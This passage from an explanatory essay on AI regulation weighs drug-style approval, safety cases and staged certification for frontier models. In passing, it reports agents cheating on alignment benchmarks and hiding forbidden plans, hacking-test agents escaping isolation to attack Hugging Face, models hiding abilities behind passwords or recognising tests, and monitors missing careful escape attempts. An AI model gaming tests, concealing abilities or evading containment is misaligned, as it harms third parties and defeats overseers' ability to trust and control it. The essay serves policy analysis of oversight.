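The researchers took several precautions against misleading results. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark was kept hidden from them until the end. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it knew the result, so that it could not invent an explanation afterwards. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

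For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In automated audits, where an AI program puts a model in situations meant to provoke bad behavior, the improved models did better in almost every comparison. The methods reduced most of the faults without eliminating them. In two runs on excessive agreement, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

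Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, enough that some would score well partly by luck.

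In another experiment, an AI model tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score in automated audits to 65 percent. The released version, which went through all of Anthropic's normal alignment training, scored 72 percent.

The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but the researchers caution that an agent making more effort to hide its cheating might be harder to catch.

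The researchers acknowledge that the benchmarks and automated audits are only substitutes for real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. The agents could work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure, which excludes new or rare faults that have no benchmark. Some faults may also appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

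*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a persuasive case that a model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI were trying to sabotage the work, because much of alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. A regulator that required automated audits would have to guard against this false confidence.

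### Could a safety case fill the gap?

Google DeepMind requires a structured argument called a safety case before a wide release. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case does not depend on any single method, so a company could combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, as long as it explained how they fit together.

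Suppose a developer claims that its next training run will not lead to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It might argue that the model has no internet connection, that monitors will catch an attempt to get one, and that staff can stop the run in time. It would then need evidence for each claim, such as the results of attempts to escape, the share of planted misbehavior that the monitors caught, and how long staff took to respond in a drill. If the monitors often missed slow, careful attacks, the evidence would show that the second claim was weak.

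On September 28, 2026, a few days after pausing its own training, OpenAI made a similar proposal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior.

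The guidelines also cover how a company runs its training. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents did.

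These are sensible safety methods, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thought they would be far better than current practice if companies fully adopted them, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted companies to count an attempted escape as an incident even if their safeguards stopped it. Otherwise, a company might learn only from the attempts that succeeded.

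By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use or from internal use to public release. It had also cut off frontier training from the live internet and was using its strongest models to look for ways a model could get out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February that no established mechanism existed for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. OpenAI's changes do not provide one, because an internal group and a committee of its own board oversee these decisions.

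Outsiders could check a safety case properly only if the developer met some further conditions:

- It would state in advance which test results would prove the argument wrong. Otherwise it could explain away any bad result.
- It would give evaluators the original records instead of a summary. Records that nobody can alter would help here.
- It would let evaluators run their own tests, with access to the model's weights and training data. In Anthropic's audit experiment, the team without such access failed.
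- It would show them the objections that its own staff had raised. OpenAI's guidelines already ask for written dissents, in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong.

Outsiders also need measurements that mean the same thing at every company. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of ability. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to base these levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

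OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. A regulator using this measure could not tell whether two companies had reached the same level, let alone whether their safeguards were adequate.

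### Should the standard or the science come first?

People who accept that AI testing is immature still disagree about whether regulators should wait for it to improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may make ineffective measures permanent, but the public may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

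Acting early could write an unproven method into law. A law based on Anthropic's first framework might have required every developer to test with a sixfold safety margin, which the company abandoned a year later because it could not justify the figure. A law that named one benchmark could do even more damage, because every developer could pass the test without making its models safer. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents trained a model to do well on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

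Companies might also write standards around what they already do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Their staff know the technology better than most officials, but the companies have an obvious interest in standards their own models can meet.

Semafor's Reed Albergotti compares today's AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of new rules and technical progress. He points out that safety tests draw on past mistakes, and AI has few so far. He also recognizes that the comparison is difficult to apply if an AI could escape human control for good, because it would be too dangerous to rely on learning from such an accident, as aviation did from its crashes.

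Hassan Shahidi, who heads the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture," he said in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association, also quoted there, thinks AI could achieve in much less time what took aviation most of the 20th century, because people already know they want safety claims that outsiders can verify.

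The best argument for requiring proof of safety before validated methods exist comes from medicine, where Congress demanded well-controlled trials before most companies knew how to run them. If a frontier developer could not sell a model without convincing evidence that it was honest, the developer would likewise have a strong reason to invent tests that its models could not recognize as tests.

However, the controlled trial already existed when Congress passed the law. British researchers had used one in the late 1940s to show that streptomycin helped patients with tuberculosis. The law made companies use and improve a method that worked. AI researchers do not yet have an equally trustworthy way to test for deception, and nobody can be sure that more money would produce one. The comparison with medicine is more convincing for weapons safeguards, because experts can at least measure how hard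 it is to get a dangerous answer.

Some proposals would develop safety standards and the science behind them together. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues for promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Companies could try these voluntarily, and regulators could then enforce the ones that worked. But companies can weaken a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, so the trial may end just as it starts to provide useful evidence.

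*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, compares AI to medicine just before the 1937 sulfanilamide disaster. But it identifies five major challenges for licensing, including how to write a complete list of safety requirements and how to design reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. It urges researchers and officials to start on these two immediately, to be ready if a licensing law passes.

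The choice is easier if a regulator separates requirements for evidence from requirements for particular safety methods. It could require developers to keep unalterable records, give outside evaluators proper access, and report how often their models recognize that they are being tested, even without a perfect test for deception. These rules would produce some of the data needed to judge the methods. Requiring every developer to use OpenAI's training against covert action would be harder to defend, because nobody knows how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

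Not every required method needs proof as strong as a drug trial's. The FAA accepts the software standard DO-178C largely on engineering judgment and long experience. AI developers do not yet have decades of safe use to cite, but a regulator could reasonably require now that safeguards against using AI to build weapons withstand attacks by experts. The rule could expire after two years unless new evidence supported renewing it.

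## Would drug-style approval work for AI models?

Drug-style approval would require developers to show a regulator that the whole model is acceptably safe before they release it. This is broader than requiring safeguards against weapons misuse to withstand expert attack, which would cover one danger. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that the conditions for such an approval system do not yet exist, though they think governments could create some of them.

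### How a model differs from a drug

Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA knows what it has approved, but a frontier model keeps changing. Suppose a regulator approves a model in March. In April the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower purpose), and in May a customer connects it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. Either change could give the model abilities that nobody tested, and no one has settled how to decide when an altered model becomes a new product.

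In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) warned that the law could define what needs approval too broadly or too narrowly. If it covers every altered model, reviewers will have so many to examine that they may miss a dangerous one. If it covers only entirely new models, a dangerous alteration may escape review. Monitoring after release is another difficulty. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about the next version of a model from reports of harm caused by the current one.

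It can also be unclear which company should apply for approval. Each drug has one sponsor that is responsible for it, and doctors and pharmacists control who gets it. With AI, one company may train a model and another may build a product on it, adding or removing safeguards. The second company's choices affect the risk, but it often lacks the expertise and model access needed for proper testing.

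The most serious mismatch is that the FDA can estimate how likely a drug is to cause a given harm, but nobody can make a similar calculation for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count cases of it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the FDA can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000.

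Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two versions of this problem. In the first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, people can list the possible harms but cannot put probabilities on them. In the second, they cannot even list all the harms. A regulator can add up the chances of separate harms only if it knows what they are, so a model that passed a test for every listed harm could still cause one that nobody had imagined. Financial regulators had this problem before the 2008 crisis. They tested whether institutions could survive a crisis, but not one in which house prices fell far enough.

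This doesn't justify banning anything that someone can imagine ending terribly. Carpenter and Ezell warn against that rule too, because a regulator also has to consider how people would respond to the danger.

Harm from AI may also spread to people who never used the model. A bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it, but a virus designed with a model's help could infect people anywhere. A country with strict approval would still be exposed to harm from models released in countries without it, so international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs.

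Finally, a regulator has to know that the tests took place. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so they are hard to hide. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and say nothing about a bad result. Even drug companies neglect tests when the FDA has less power over them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

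### What would make approval workable?

Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the greatest. One is enforcing strict rules on testing and release. The other, perhaps more important, is the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe. Approval would become more workable if:

- researchers developed standard tests, so that results meant the same thing at every company.
- developers gave regulators deeper access and kept better records.
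- the most capable models continued to come from a few large companies, which are easier to watch than hundreds of small ones.
- regulators could detect secret training, for example from the computing power it uses.
- countries agreed on minimum rules.

The third condition holds for now because there are only about five frontier developers. The first condition is far from met, because models can recognize tests and behave differently in them.

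Governments could work toward the other conditions by starting with lighter rules, as the United States did with drugs. A 1906 act let officials remove bad drugs from sale, and Congress added review before sale only in 1938, after scientists had learned more about testing. Regulators could similarly use registration and incident reports to learn which AI dangers to look for. They will learn less than they could from the current state laws, because California and Illinois generally require a report only after a death or injury.

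Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may fail if the first disaster is so severe that there is no good way to recover from it and apply the lesson.

### A check at every stage

*Certified Safe* answers some of these doubts by spreading approval over a model's whole development. Its plan borrows from the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs and imagines a new Federal AI Administration. The regulator would check each model above 10²⁶ operations at several points:

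| Stage | What the developer does | What it needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimates how much computing power training will use | A report to the regulator |
| Before training | Describes the design, predicts the model's abilities, and sets out safety and security measures | Permission to train |
| Training | Tests partly trained versions, and agrees safety requirements and a test plan with the regulator | Acceptance of the requirements, the plan and the finished model |
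| Before release | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Permission to release, with conditions |
| After release | Retests the model and reports incidents | Continued compliance, since the regulator can suspend or revoke approval |

The predictions are the most original part. Suppose a developer predicts that, a third of the way through training, its model will solve between 20 and 30 percent of a set of hacking problems. If the model solves 60 percent, the developer has to revise its later predictions, and the regulator can demand tighter security or stop the training. Developers therefore have a reason to learn to forecast accurately, since underestimating a model's abilities risks having its training stopped and overestimating them means paying for unnecessary safeguards.

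The regulator would also repeat some of the developer's tests, without saying in advance which ones, to make cheating harder. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and it misled American regulators until an employee told them the truth in 2015. An AI developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password, as researchers have done. It could also submit one model and release another.

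The plan in *Certified Safe* would therefore give regulators more chances to catch a problem than a single review before release. It would do less about unknown dangers, because it depends on a complete list of safety requirements that nobody yet knows how to write. *Certified Safe* also lists as an unsolved problem how to catch a company that secretly uses an unapproved model for its own work.

### When the harm comes before release

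In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it.

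Approval before release would not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. It might have made such an attack more likely, since a regulator that demands evidence about hacking ability will cause companies to run more hacking tests, and this attack happened during one.

The closest match in drug law is the FDA's 30-day check before a company first gives a new drug to people. An AI regulator could use a similar check to ask how a developer will isolate its agents, who will watch them and how quickly staff can shut them down. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, so asking about monitoring might have exposed the weakness.

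*Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission to train, and the review for that permission could include the same questions. But a written plan would not show whether the agents were actually isolated, so an inspector would have to try to get out of the test environment, or watch someone else try, before the dangerous test began. Any check of this kind would need a law that covers models used inside a company, as some bills in Congress would.

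### Could reviewers keep up?

*Certified Safe* cites figures showing that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in model capability changed hands about every seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times during an 11-month review. A model that was the best when its developer applied would probably be out of date by the time it was approved.

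AI reviews need not take that long. Drug trials are slow because patients take months or years to get better or worse, while many model tests can finish within days once someone has built them. *Certified Safe* also proposes that the regulator and developer agree on the tests during training, which usually lasts several months, so that less work remains at the end.

Suppose training takes four months and the final review takes six weeks. If the regulator waited until training ended and then spent two months agreeing on tests before the review, the delay would be about three and a half months. Agreeing on the tests during training would cut the delay by more than half, to six weeks. That is still nearly as long as a typical lead lasts, and a difficult case would take longer. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how to keep delays acceptable without making the reviews less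 reliable.

An approval delay matters less if rivals face it too. If every developer waited six weeks, they would all launch later but in the same order. Delays would harm competition mainly if they were uneven or if some competitors did not have to wait.

### Who would do the reviewing?

Governments have few people who can examine a frontier model. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for its smaller American counterpart, now called CAISI. By comparison, the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at American agencies in 2022.

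Hiring more AI experts will be hard. *Certified Safe* cites 2020 research that found only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government. AI companies pay far more, and some applicants dislike security checks or want more freedom to choose their research.

But an AI regulator would have few products to review. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes ten specialists eight weeks. The reviews would take 1,600 person-weeks a year, or about 36 full-time specialists if each works 45 weeks. An agency the size of the British institute could manage that, although watching every training run and inspecting every laboratory would take many more people.

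Companies could pay for the extra staff, as they do at the FDA, where industry fees supply slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products. The regulator could also borrow academics for particular reviews or let developers run most of the tests themselves. Relying on developers would need care, since Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's work on the 737 MAX.

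### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

The FDA regulates any drug that someone wants to sell in the United States, wherever it is made. An AI regulator could similarly block a foreign company's sales to American customers or fine the company. It would have much less power over a developer that posts its model's weights on a foreign website for anyone to copy. If American models became slower to arrive or harder to use, more people might turn to foreign ones, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack.

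The FDA can tell pharmacies to return a dangerous drug, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A regulator would therefore need to be stricter before an open release. It would have to test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, because some users will try the same. *Certified Safe* calls for tests that match what people could do with a model once they have it.

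Large training runs are hard to hide. They need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies could check who their biggest customers are, as banks do. These checks become less useful as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast that put the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by the 10²⁶ threshold at more than $150 million that year, but only $1 million by 2028. A regulator would have to either lower its threshold and review many more developers, or accept that some dangerous models would escape review. At best, requiring approval would delay the spread of a dangerous ability for a few years, which could still give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare.

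Strict rules do not always drive an industry to countries with weak ones. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved toward the American standard. Companies wanted to sell in the United States, so they had to meet its rules. That pressure would also affect commercial AI companies, but not a government developing models for its own use.

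### Does slow approval cost lives?

Critics of the FDA argue that it counts the people a bad drug would hurt but not those who die waiting for a good one. Beta blockers are their best-known example. European doctors could prescribe several years before American doctors could, and the FDA did not approve one for preventing deaths in heart attack survivors until 1981. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularized the term "drug lag", estimated in the 1970s that beta blockers such as practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year.

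The estimate has two weaknesses. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Doctors were also slow to prescribe beta blockers after approval. If Wardell's figure assumed that every eligible patient would take the drug, but only 21 percent did, as among older patients in New Jersey, the delay would still have caused about 2,100 deaths a year.

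In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the whole 1962 law. He found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that there were similar declines in other countries. Some of the missing drugs may also have been ineffective, as many of those cleared before 1962 turned out to be.

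Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken at most 56,000 years. But speed may have caused less visible harm. That same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis.

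These studies support hiring enough reviewers more clearly than they support abolishing review. They also suggest that the standard of proof should depend on what is at stake. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept about a 24 percent chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5 percent, because dying patients have little to lose by trying an unproven drug. By the same reasoning, an AI model that could cause a catastrophe should face a stricter standard, because a wrong approval could kill people who never agreed to take the risk.

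Delaying a useful model also has downsides. The model might have helped scientists find a treatment or a hospital repair its software before criminals attacked.

People who want slower AI development accept those downsides because they think more time would make AI safer. Researchers could improve their tests, companies could secure their models, and governments could prepare for new kinds of attack. Amodei gave a version of this argument when Anthropic delayed its next training run. Suppose a six-month delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, saving 10,000 lives on average. If having the model six months earlier would have saved 20,000 lives through better medicine, the delay would still be a mistake. Nobody knows either number, so people's views on delay depend heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

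Delaying release also does not necessarily slow development. A company waiting for approval could use the finished model internally to build the next one. Slowing the race between developers would require a check on training or internal use as well.

### Would approval protect the largest companies?

OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, which made some people suspect that the company wanted to keep out rivals. Requiring approval can keep out rivals even if nobody intends it. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products, while a new one has to pay for them before it has sold anything. *Certified Safe* also cites research showing that drug regulators tend to review established companies faster and ask them for less evidence.

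*Certified Safe* treats the burden on small companies as a fairly easy objection to answer. A high computing threshold would exempt most of them, and the government could subsidize those that crossed it. The FDA already waives its application fee for a small company's first drug. A developer that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford a review, although waiting for a decision may still hurt it more than it hurts a company with other models on sale.

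That answer would be weaker if training costs fell as forecast, because many more small companies might then need approval. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works better in an industry with few companies, since officials can watch them more closely. A regulator might therefore have little reason to welcome newcomers, even if the added competition would benefit buyers.

Vague rules would make the problem worse. Large companies can ask officials what a standard means, as OpenAI and Anthropic could with the White House's secret review framework, but a new company may not get the chance. If a regulator published the general requirements of its tests, its deadlines and the reasons for its decisions, a new company would at least know what it had to prove.
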